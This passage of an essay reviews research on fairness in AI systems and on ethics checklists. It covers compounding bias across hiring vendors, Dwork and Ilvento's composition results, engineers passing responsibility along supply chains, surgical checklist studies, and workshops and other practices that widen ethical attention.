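Decisions made after the model produces its result are easy to miss for a similar reason. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the term "framing trap" for the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. In the narrowest frame, a developer asks only whether the model predicts its labels accurately. In a wider frame, the developer also examines the data and can ask whether the model treats groups differently. Only the widest frame includes the people and institutions that act on the predictions.

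Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A vendor might promise that racial disparities will stay below a certain limit if courts use its thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But the software only advises, and judges sometimes ignore it. Suppose it recommends releasing 60 of 100 white defendants and 60 of 100 Black defendants, and the judge follows every recommendation except for 15 Black defendants, who are detained instead of released. The court has released 60% of the white defendants and 45% of the Black defendants, but a test of the software's recommendations would show no disparity.

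This complicates the obvious remedy for the hiring portal, having people review the rejections. Recruiters might forgive a year spent travelling more readily than a year of illness, and so restore mostly applicants who are not disabled. The company would have to compare the groups again after the review. Even so, the rejections deserve the most attention. Selbst and colleagues point out that wrongly passing a résumé makes a little extra work for an employer, while wrongly rejecting one ends the process for that candidate. Interviewers can correct the software's mistakes about the 315 people who passed, but they never meet the other 685.

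The framing trap is an argument about how researchers study fairness, and the paper includes no observations of teams using checklists. The argument explains how a sound test can support a false conclusion, but it doesn't address whether passing the test makes people less likely to look at the judge or the recruiter.

### Can fair parts make an unfair whole?

The portal's software probably also came from more than one company. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe hiring systems in which one vendor's software extracts information from résumés, another vendor's software ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the score applicants must reach. Each party may test its own part.

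Small gaps can add up along such a chain. Suppose the first tool passes 80% of men and 68% of women, a ratio of 0.85. The next tool passes 40% of the remaining men and 34% of the remaining women, also a ratio of 0.85. Both vendors satisfy the four-fifths rule. But 32% of the men get through both tools and only about 23% of the women, and the ratio for the whole process is

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

which is below 0.8. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that slight unfairness can compound in this way when several systems disadvantage the same people, and describes how fairness guarantees combine as little understood.

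Parts can also fail together when each is completely fair by its own standard. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this using a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances. One of their examples is a web page with room for a single advertisement. An employer and a seller of household goods both want the space, and the seller wins whenever both bid. A visitor's chance of seeing the job advertisement is then

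(1 − p) × q

where p is the chance that the seller bids for that visitor and q is the chance that the employer does.

Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, so q is 0.5 for both. One has small children and buys many household goods, so the seller bids for that person 80% of the time and for the other person 20% of the time. Both advertisers have behaved fairly, because the two people are equally qualified but shop differently. Yet the parent sees the job advertisement 10% of the time, while the other person sees it 40% of the time.

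The proof shows that such failures are possible for almost any pair of tasks, but not that every combination fails. As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento suggest that the page first choose at random which kind of advertisement to consider, then let only that advertiser decide. If it chooses each kind half the time, both people see the job advertisement 25% of the time. They also show that parts that seem unfair can form a fair system, so testing the parts separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that people should analyse bias in the whole system.

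Measurements of real models are less alarming than the proof. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three language models discuss whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or would default on a loan, then compared the models' accuracy for men and women. In one group, the models had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when working alone and 13.3 or 13.6 points when working together, depending on how they exchanged views. Another group had a smaller gap together than any of its members had alone.

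Across all 20 groups, the median change on most measures was a reduction in bias. The accuracy gap typically shrank by about 3% in the income task and 8% in the loan task. In extreme cases bias grew as much as tenfold, although such a rise can still be small if the original gap was close to zero. The income test used only 488 people, so a change of two percentage points may be partly chance. The individual models were also already biased, so the experiment tested whether combining models can increase bias, not whether models that each pass a fairness test can fail it when combined.

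Some parts of an AI system are hard to tell apart, and *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the ingredients of a blended soup. A company that adapts another company's model can undo that model's fairness, deliberately or not, and the original developer's choices can still limit how well the adapted model meets other goals.

Hopkins and colleagues also studied explanations, which matter to people whom software rejects. If each company in a chain bases its explanation on its supplier's, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, people who followed such an explanation had to change more about themselves to get a different result than people who followed an explanation of the whole system. The models were small and artificial, so the size of the effect in real hiring is unknown. But a rejected applicant could plausibly be told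 to take another course when the real obstacle was a gap in employment.

Fixing one part can sometimes be enough. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports reducing unfairness in systems that look up documents before a language model writes an answer, by changing only the reranker, which orders the documents. Work on a single step can therefore improve the whole, as long as someone measures the final output and has a reason for choosing that step.

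In hiring, the person who discovers a problem may be unable to fix it. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that employers carry the legal risk without being able to inspect the vendor's software. New York's law puts all its duties on employers, and vendors can decline to join an audit by citing trade secrets. If the company in the example did compute the ratio of 0.45, only the vendor could change what the model rewards, and the vendor could not make the company review its rejections. The software may also change after an audit. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) lists constant change among the reasons AI supply chains are hard to audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi base their argument on published research and the text of laws, and did not measure a working system in which every part complied.

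### Why engineers left the questions to someone else

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022; journal version 2023) gives the fullest account of how people inside these chains think about their duties. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI, mostly for about an hour each. The participants, all but one of them men, worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa for companies of all sizes, universities and open-source projects.

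Programmers have built large systems from separate modules since the 1970s. Each module hides its inner workings, so programmers can use it without understanding it and can work on different modules at the same time. Widder and Nafus argue that this structure also shapes what engineers think they need to know about other people. A developer can treat the people who use a module, and those it might hurt, as outside the job.

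Participants thought that responsibility grew as a product came closer to its final use, yet those at every stage tended to place it elsewhere. One compared his work to making equipment that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who had built a machine-translation demo accepted that its output might be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was much closer to the users, but he was glad that programme managers stood between him and them, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

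Companies were asking these engineers to complete ethics assessments, which often required knowledge from outside their module. One participant struggled with a privacy questionnaire because it asked how the company secured its storage, which only the IT department knew. Another, who worked on body-scanning technology, was unsure whether he had the authority to answer the questions that were about the whole business rather than the statistical model. At a different company, where engineers usually filled in the assessment, a user researcher thought someone who talked to customers might do it better, but said it "was not my role".

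The work also had low status. Some teams gave it to contractors because "every task can be a trap" that takes far longer than expected. One team had a contractor write its first model card. Forms completed by contractors may reveal little about what the rest of the team thinks, or whether it has thought about the questions at all.

Most of this differs from substituting a checklist for wider ethics, because the engineers readily acknowledged possible harms and did not say that a completed form had settled them. They thought the remaining questions were somebody else's job, much as many employees at the company Moharana and colleagues studied left accessibility to specialists.

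One participant, who did AI research for the military, fits the critics' claim about attention more closely. He wanted more discussion of mathematical bias in weapons but was less concerned about bias in whom his customers chose to aim them at. Widder and Nafus think that well-known scandals and privacy laws have taught developers to recognise some harms and not others. Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. But without those laws and scandals, the military researcher might not have thought about bias at all.

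The researchers also suggest that model cards may appeal to developers because the matter seems settled once someone has written the card. This is their interpretation, and they quote no participant who said it. If they are right, it would be substitution on a small scale.

Several participants looked beyond their own module. The body-scanning team scanned one another, talked about how it felt, and changed the design after trials with users. The only woman interviewed had watched videos of garment workers whom a client wanted her team's software to track. They worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and the system would have recorded them as doing nothing during their breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people. Direct contact with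 the people affected, or at least video of them, seems to have moved the first two teams.

### When is it legitimate to leave a duty to others?

Defenders of narrow checks can reply that nobody should expect one check to cover everything. An electrician who certifies a building's wiring has not neglected the plumbing. Hopkins and colleagues regard the division of AI work among many companies as a natural sign that the industry is maturing, since it lowers costs and lets people specialise. On this view, an engineer may leave a question unanswered if somebody else has the duty to answer it. That person must also know about the duty and have the information and power to carry it out.

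The interviews include cases where leaving ethical decisions to others worked. The virtual-reality company vetted its customers, so an engineer there could reasonably leave the choice of customers to colleagues. Executives at another company cancelled two large contracts on ethical grounds. The participant who described the cancellations agreed with them, though he first heard of them in an announcement and would have liked the chance to be involved.

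More often, participants assumed that someone else had the duty without knowing whether anyone did. One worked on a framework that the US Army might have been using, but could not find out whether it was. The people who completed assessments lacked the facts, while the user researcher, who had some of them, was not asked to take part. Still, Widder and Nafus interviewed people from many separate chains rather than following one product through its whole chain, so the translation engineer's client, for example, may have tested carefully for bias. The interviews are good evidence that engineers pass duties on, but they don't reliably show how often nobody takes on those duties.

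Naming a person for each duty is not enough if that person cannot act. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), reviews another study by Widder and colleagues in which software engineers identified many ethical concerns without a checklist. Their main difficulty was getting those concerns addressed. Some feared losing their jobs, and others needed to keep theirs to stay in the country.

In the hiring example, each party can defend what it did and may have done its own job well. The accessibility team tested the form, the auditor compared the groups it was hired to compare, the vendor left the hiring process to its customer, and the customer assumed that the vendor had tested its model. The division of labour fails because nobody is responsible for asking what happens to disabled applicants between submitting the form and being rejected.

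Widder and Nafus propose closing such gaps through "located accountability", an idea they take from Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and work. Developers cannot foresee every use of a module, so a checklist that requires them to will get poor answers. Under located accountability, they instead answer for what they know from their own position in the work and for their relationships with the people who supply their materials and use what they make.

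The proposal has three versions, the mildest of which keeps the modules as they are. Each developer adds what they know to a model card that accompanies the software, and a manager decides who answers which part. The hiring vendor could record that its model rewards unbroken employment, and the employer could add that nobody reviews the rejections. Anyone who read both entries would have a good chance of spotting the problem. But the card would help only if somebody read it, and the people the software harms would still have no part in the process.

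In a more ambitious version, customers would strengthen their links with suppliers by asking harder questions and writing the answers into contracts, as buyers of physical goods often do. In the most radical version, developers would give up modules where possible and build software with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus cite a project in North Carolina in which researchers worked with community health workers on a patient intake form. The work took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of less frequent ones.

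Nobody has compared the three versions, and few employers would spend two years on an application form. Working more closely with the vendor would take the hiring company much less time. Before signing the contract, a manager could ask how the model scores people who have been out of work, and who will read their applications if it rejects them.

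## When does a checklist lead people to consider more?

A manager buying hiring software might bring the vendor a checklist of two questions: how does the software score people who have been out of work, and who will read the rejected applications? The answers may lead the manager to think about illness, prejudiced recruiters or a right of appeal, though neither question mentions them. Defenders of checklists expect a good list to widen attention like this. Nobody has counted the people an ethics checklist protected, but researchers have counted deaths before and after surgical teams began using a checklist.

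### Two studies of surgery

Researchers working with the World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item checklist for operations. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are steps that somebody can confirm, such as counting the sponges or giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Others start a conversation, such as having everyone give their name and role, or having the surgeon describe any critical or unexpected steps.

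Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

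| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both falls in the 2009 study were statistically significant, unlike those in Ontario. Ontario's rates were already lower, probably in part because about 61% of its operations were day surgery. Its result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Even a 20% fall would be far smaller than the drop of nearly half in the death rate at the eight hospitals in the 2009 study.

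One explanation is that the eight hospitals prepared more thoroughly. Each had a local investigator leading the project and support from management, and the researchers visited every site. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require team training. More than a third of the Ontario hospitals started using a checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began.

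Another possible explanation is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010, but the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape thought that figure unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell sharply only for those patients. But staff may be more likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients are already in greater danger.

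The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit, because people often work better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the results, though teams without an observer could still have known about the study.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that the listed steps did not account for all of the fall in complications. At one of the eight, staff had already carried out all six tracked safety measures for 94% of patients, and this figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new introductions and briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but chance or the Hawthorne effect could have produced the same fall.

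Later research has not settled the matter. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that adverse events after surgery did not consistently improve. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods in a response published by Longwoods.

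Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance while their patients did little better, which supports the worry that people tick boxes carelessly. The idea that a list distracts people from whatever it leaves out has less support. Such distraction would probably make other complications more common, but the overall complication rate did not rise in either study. Two of the 17 complications that Urbach and colleagues examined became slightly more common in Ontario, but both remained rare, and unplanned returns to the operating room became less common.

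### Why ethical questions are harder to list

A nurse who counts surgical sponges finds out within minutes whether one is missing, and everybody agrees on what to do if it is. Ethical questions seldom have such clear answers or agreed remedies. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that a surveillance camera raises different problems in a prison, an airport and a school. Remedies can also conflict. Detailed logs of an AI system's actions make it easier to hold someone accountable, but they may expose private information.

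Another difficulty is getting feedback. Surgeons can learn within 30 days whether a patient developed an infection, but a job applicant rejected by software may never find out why, and the company may never hear from that person again. Without feedback, people who write ethics checklists have little way of knowing which items prevent harm and which only take up time.

The surgical checklist items that start a conversation are easier to adapt for design teams. There is no correct answer to record when surgeons say what they expect to go wrong, but an anaesthetist who hears them may notice a problem. Prégent and Grinbaum wrote their AI ethics checklist to prompt discussion in a similar way. It has questions under seven headings, including privacy, fairness and human oversight, and they deliberately left it incomplete. Groups of up to seven people discuss an invented project, decide which problems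 are most serious, and usually choose no more than eight remedies.

Prégent and Grinbaum tried the method in eleven sessions in 2026 with 432 people, 250 of them in one exercise for engineering students. People with legal training quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical reliability and safety. Policymakers often started with discrimination and well-being. Technical experts sometimes spent most of their time on one technical problem.

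They did this with a checklist covering seven areas in front of them, so a broad list does not guarantee broad attention. The differences between professions also suggest that people bring some of their narrowness with them. Prégent and Grinbaum advise facilitators to steer technical groups towards other kinds of problem and to leave disagreements unresolved. They kept informal notes and did not measure what participants learned, so it is unknown whether anyone noticed more on their next real project.

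### Tools that people had to use

Boyd's experiment is the closest test of whether a document leads people to consider more. Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. In her 2021 journal article, she reports that 11 of the 23 engineers had the datasheet. She had chosen a dataset with ethical problems and gave everyone the same task. In a group this small, a few unusually alert engineers could have influenced the comparison. Having to think aloud may also have made both groups more reflective than they would be at work.

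A datasheet differs from most checklists because somebody has already filled it in. An engineer who reads in a datasheet that the people in a set of photographs never agreed to their use can respond right away, while an engineer given the checklist item "Did people consent?" must first find out and may have nobody to ask. Boyd's result is therefore better evidence for giving people information about a product than for giving them questions.

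An engineer can notice a problem without knowing what to do about it. Boyd later built a digital guide that helps engineers understand an ethical concern in context and find technical tools to address it.

*Ethically Aligned Design*, by Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), describes five student teams at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland that had to use the RESOLVEDD strategy, a method they did not want, while designing a futuristic product. Each team had four or five students. The strategy comes from business ethics and has nine steps, in which people review the facts of a case, consider possible solutions and their effects, and defend a decision.

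The students disliked the method and cared more about whether their product would be useful and viable. They doubted that the documents they had to write would help anyone. Yet Vakkuri and colleagues found that having to write them made the students reflect on their own responsibility and left a record of their decisions and reasons. The teams adapted the method, and group discussion proved an effective way to deal with ethical issues.

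The students were less willing to say who would answer for harm. Some argued that nobody needed to, because the product was only a concept, and others passed accountability to the user. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that RESOLVEDD "does not deliver accountability". They also concluded that the benefit would end once nobody required the method, though they report no follow-up after the course.

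This is only modest evidence against the idea that compulsory ethics work makes people complacent, because the study had no comparison group without the method and students have a reason to write thoughtful documents for their teachers. Vakkuri and colleagues also claimed that the "mere presence" of an ethical tool increases responsibility. A 2018 experiment makes that doubtful. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling some of them to consider the ACM's code of ethics had no observable effect on their decisions. The Finnish students, however, had to work through nine steps and write down their reasoning, which involves much more than having a code at hand.

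### Levers that open a discussion

Katie Shilton uses the term "values levers" for routine practices that open a discussion of values and help a team agree to design for them. Her 2013 article *Values Levers* describes her time with an American university laboratory that built phone software for collecting personal data. Team members discussed privacy when they tried the software on themselves and saw how much their own records revealed, and also when they needed approval from the university's research ethics board. Both practices gave them a reason to debate surveillance more generally, though neither was designed to do so.

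Official reviews can work as levers outside universities too. Shilton and Daniel Greene later studied online forums for app developers. Apple checks apps before it allows them into its store, and the prospect of rejection led iPhone developers to discuss privacy. Android developers also discussed privacy, but other parts of their work prompted them to. In both the laboratory and the app store, the discussion was mostly about privacy, a value the review already covered. Critics of checklists want to know whether a review can also lead people to consider values it does not cover.

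For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and held five workshops, with 23 participants from 17 companies in all. One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company had rejected them several times. The company already required every team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching a product, so a colleague suggested adding questions about fairness to it.

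The company accepted the combined form. The data scientist explained that "we don't have to persuade people to fill out this form", because they already had to. People from other teams then got in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness too. Elsewhere in the study, a product manager described the same tactic of adding "little things" to the company's privacy work instead of creating a separate process. Deng and colleagues call this "piggybacking".

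In this case, the required privacy form gave people an opportunity to consider fairness, which a separate checklist had failed to do. But the form had no fairness questions until somebody added them, and that depended on the data scientist and colleagues caring about fairness. An organisation without such people might have kept its ten privacy questions for years.

The evidence is also thin. Four participants described attaching fairness work to privacy procedures, and all four worked for companies with at least 25,000 employees. Smaller firms may have no established privacy review to build on. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the extra questions changed any product, and they had recruited people who already worked on fairness. A company could learn more by adding the questions for a random half of its teams, then comparing the two groups on the fairness of their products and the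 quality of their privacy answers. If fairness crowded out privacy, the teams with the extra questions should give worse privacy answers.

The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last and wanted senior managers to fund fairness work properly. Combining fairness and privacy can also hide conflicts between them. To compare a model's errors across races, a team needs to know people's race, but a privacy reviewer may prefer that the team not collect that information. Someone has to discuss whether to collect it, and putting both sets of questions on one form does not ensure that anyone will.

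Other participants worked with engineers' existing habits instead of using a form. One product manager scored each feature from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no analysis of fairness, because engineers "just don't like low scores". This got the engineers' attention, but other participants who relied on numbers felt that doing so lost much of what fairness meant. As in Nguyen's account of value capture, people who start on a problem because of a score may later care only about the score.

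Teams can treat a discussion, like a checklist item, as something to complete once. When a UX practitioner in the study scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist on the team objected that they had already held one and "get the answer". This remark comes closer to showing a completed task substituting for ethical thinking than most of what practitioners have told researchers. Because the workshop was open-ended, replacing a form with a conversation would not necessarily remove the problem.

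### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Reviews often come too late to affect a product's purpose. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023), Google staff argue that review boards mostly act in the later stages of development, after teams have settled many questions among themselves. Their Moral Imagination programme tries to reach teams earlier and change how they think about their responsibilities. They present it as an addition to formal reviews, not a replacement.

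*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 of these workshops, held between 2019 and 2025 with about 1,000 participants. Teams volunteered, so those least interested in ethics probably stayed away. The researchers studied a programme they had developed and run themselves, and they did not formally measure outcomes. They say they cannot rule out bias in their own favour, and they describe their conclusions as hypotheses.

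A workshop usually lasts one or two days and has three phases. In "Reflect", facilitators tell a story set in the future about the team's technology, and participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to misuse it. In "Articulate", they discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for, and what remains uncertain. In "Action", they write "responsibility objectives", which commit the team to specific investigations, design changes or reviews.

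A team that makes hiring software might start with a story about a bookkeeper who returns to work after surgery and receives twenty automatic rejections. One engineer would play the bookkeeper and another a busy recruiter. The team would then debate whether steady employment is a fair sign of a good worker, and finally commit to comparing results for people with and without career gaps before the next release.

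Some participants engaged with an ethical problem but then treated it as someone else's responsibility. Facilitators noted remarks such as "that's a policy decision" and "legal would need to weigh in". Others asked what would happen if users chose to accept the terms. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed similarly passed responsibility along the supply chain. The participants at Google had volunteered to spend a day or more on ethics, so a lack of interest probably doesn't fully explain their response. Lange and colleagues attribute it to professional training that places ethical responsibility elsewhere.

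When teams put their objectives into the documents that set their goals or product requirements, the issues continued to come up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace". Writing the objectives down plausibly helped, because teams return to their planning documents regularly and managers use them to judge progress. But the teams that wrote objectives may have been the most committed ones, and they might have remembered the issues anyway.

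Other materials sometimes outlasted formal documents. After one workshop, the company reorganised and the team had to shelve its objectives, but the striking presentation and internal website it had also produced kept the discussion going among neighbouring teams. Lange and colleagues recognise that written objectives also risk turning a difficult ethical question into a small task the team can finish.

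Some resistance came from earlier ethics exercises. At a workshop for a computing infrastructure team, an engineer said that "ethics is subjective", and several colleagues doubted that ethics applied to them. Facilitators later traced this to corporate training that had seemed abstract and remote from engineering. Other sceptics had been through mandatory training or an ethics review that gave them advice they could not apply.

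If the facilitators are right, a poor compulsory exercise can reduce later ethical work by making people cynical. This differs from substitution because these engineers thought ethics had little to offer them, not that the training had settled their responsibilities.

The facilitators sometimes had to abandon their plan. One product team, struggling with a major change to its technology, described the planned exercises as a "rigid checklist". The facilitators stopped and asked which technical problem worried the team most. The answer revealed a conflict between fairness and the need to serve more users, which the team had been avoiding. The planned questions had not uncovered this conflict, but without the workshop the team might have kept avoiding it.

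### Choosing between the options

Nobody has compared these arrangements with one another in similar teams. They also address different failures, so an organisation may need several of them.

| Arrangement | What it can add | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Problems that the list's writers did not foresee | A hurried team gives a vague answer |
| Group discussion | Knowledge that only some members have | Senior people dominate, or everyone agrees too quickly |
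| A named owner for each issue | Somebody who follows it up after the meeting | The owner lacks time or authority |
| Power to delay a release | A reason for managers to act | Teams hide problems to protect the schedule |
| Wider organisational support | Time, training and protection for those who object | A change of leaders or budget removes it |

Open questions and discussion are the most direct way to broaden narrow attention, but a discussion can be narrow too. At one Google workshop, a senior manager defended decisions he had already made and posted his views in the shared chat while others were meant to be thinking quietly, and junior staff said little. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke and invited junior colleagues by name to contribute. By the afternoon, junior engineers were openly challenging the manager's account. Lange and colleagues recommend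 groups of 8 to 16, having found that larger groups tended to make more superficial commitments.

Giving each issue an owner makes it harder for people to leave a problem to someone else. With the surgical checklist, before the first cut, the surgeon covers the difficult steps and expected blood loss, the anaesthetist covers concerns about the patient, and the nurses cover sterility and equipment, so no one person has to be responsible for safety as a whole. Nadine, the data scientist in the European city team, had the title of Ethics Owner and found the role too much for her. Sharing the issues among several people might have helped, if each had time for the work.

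An owner without authority can still be overruled. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a UX worker he calls Francine. She and some colleagues learned that a client who wanted help with their company's software was involved in harming migrant families. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection, and her immediate manager seemed supportive. But a senior executive in effect told them to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

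Francine had noticed the problem, understood it and spoken up, so giving her a better checklist would have changed little. Wong argues that researchers have focused too much on tools for individual workers and should also try to change company processes, professional communities and law. He counts Shilton's levers among the social and organisational factors that affect whether people can do ethical work.

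The executive feared that anybody might refuse work because of their personal values. A company can meet part of that objection by agreeing in advance on clear requirements for which findings will delay a release. The product manager in Madaio and colleagues' study who said that accessibility problems "definitely block shipping" was describing a rule that did not depend on one person's conscience. Such a rule is harder to write for a question like whether a system should exist, but a company could still require a named executive to answer that question in writing before release.

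Organisational support affects all the other arrangements, because somebody has to do the work. One machine-learning engineer in Deng and colleagues' study used spare time to write an introduction to AI fairness for coworkers, which the company later gave to all new employees. Others said that work on fairness did not count in their annual evaluations. A company that wants people to raise problems outside the official list could start by counting the hours they spend on those problems.

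The company with the accessible hiring portal could try this without a new ethics programme. It could keep its WCAG test and add an open question to the same review about who can complete the form and still be treated unfairly afterwards. Recruiters and disabled applicants would discuss the answer with the team. One person would then have to find out how the vendor's model treats career gaps, and the portal would not go live until that person had a reply.
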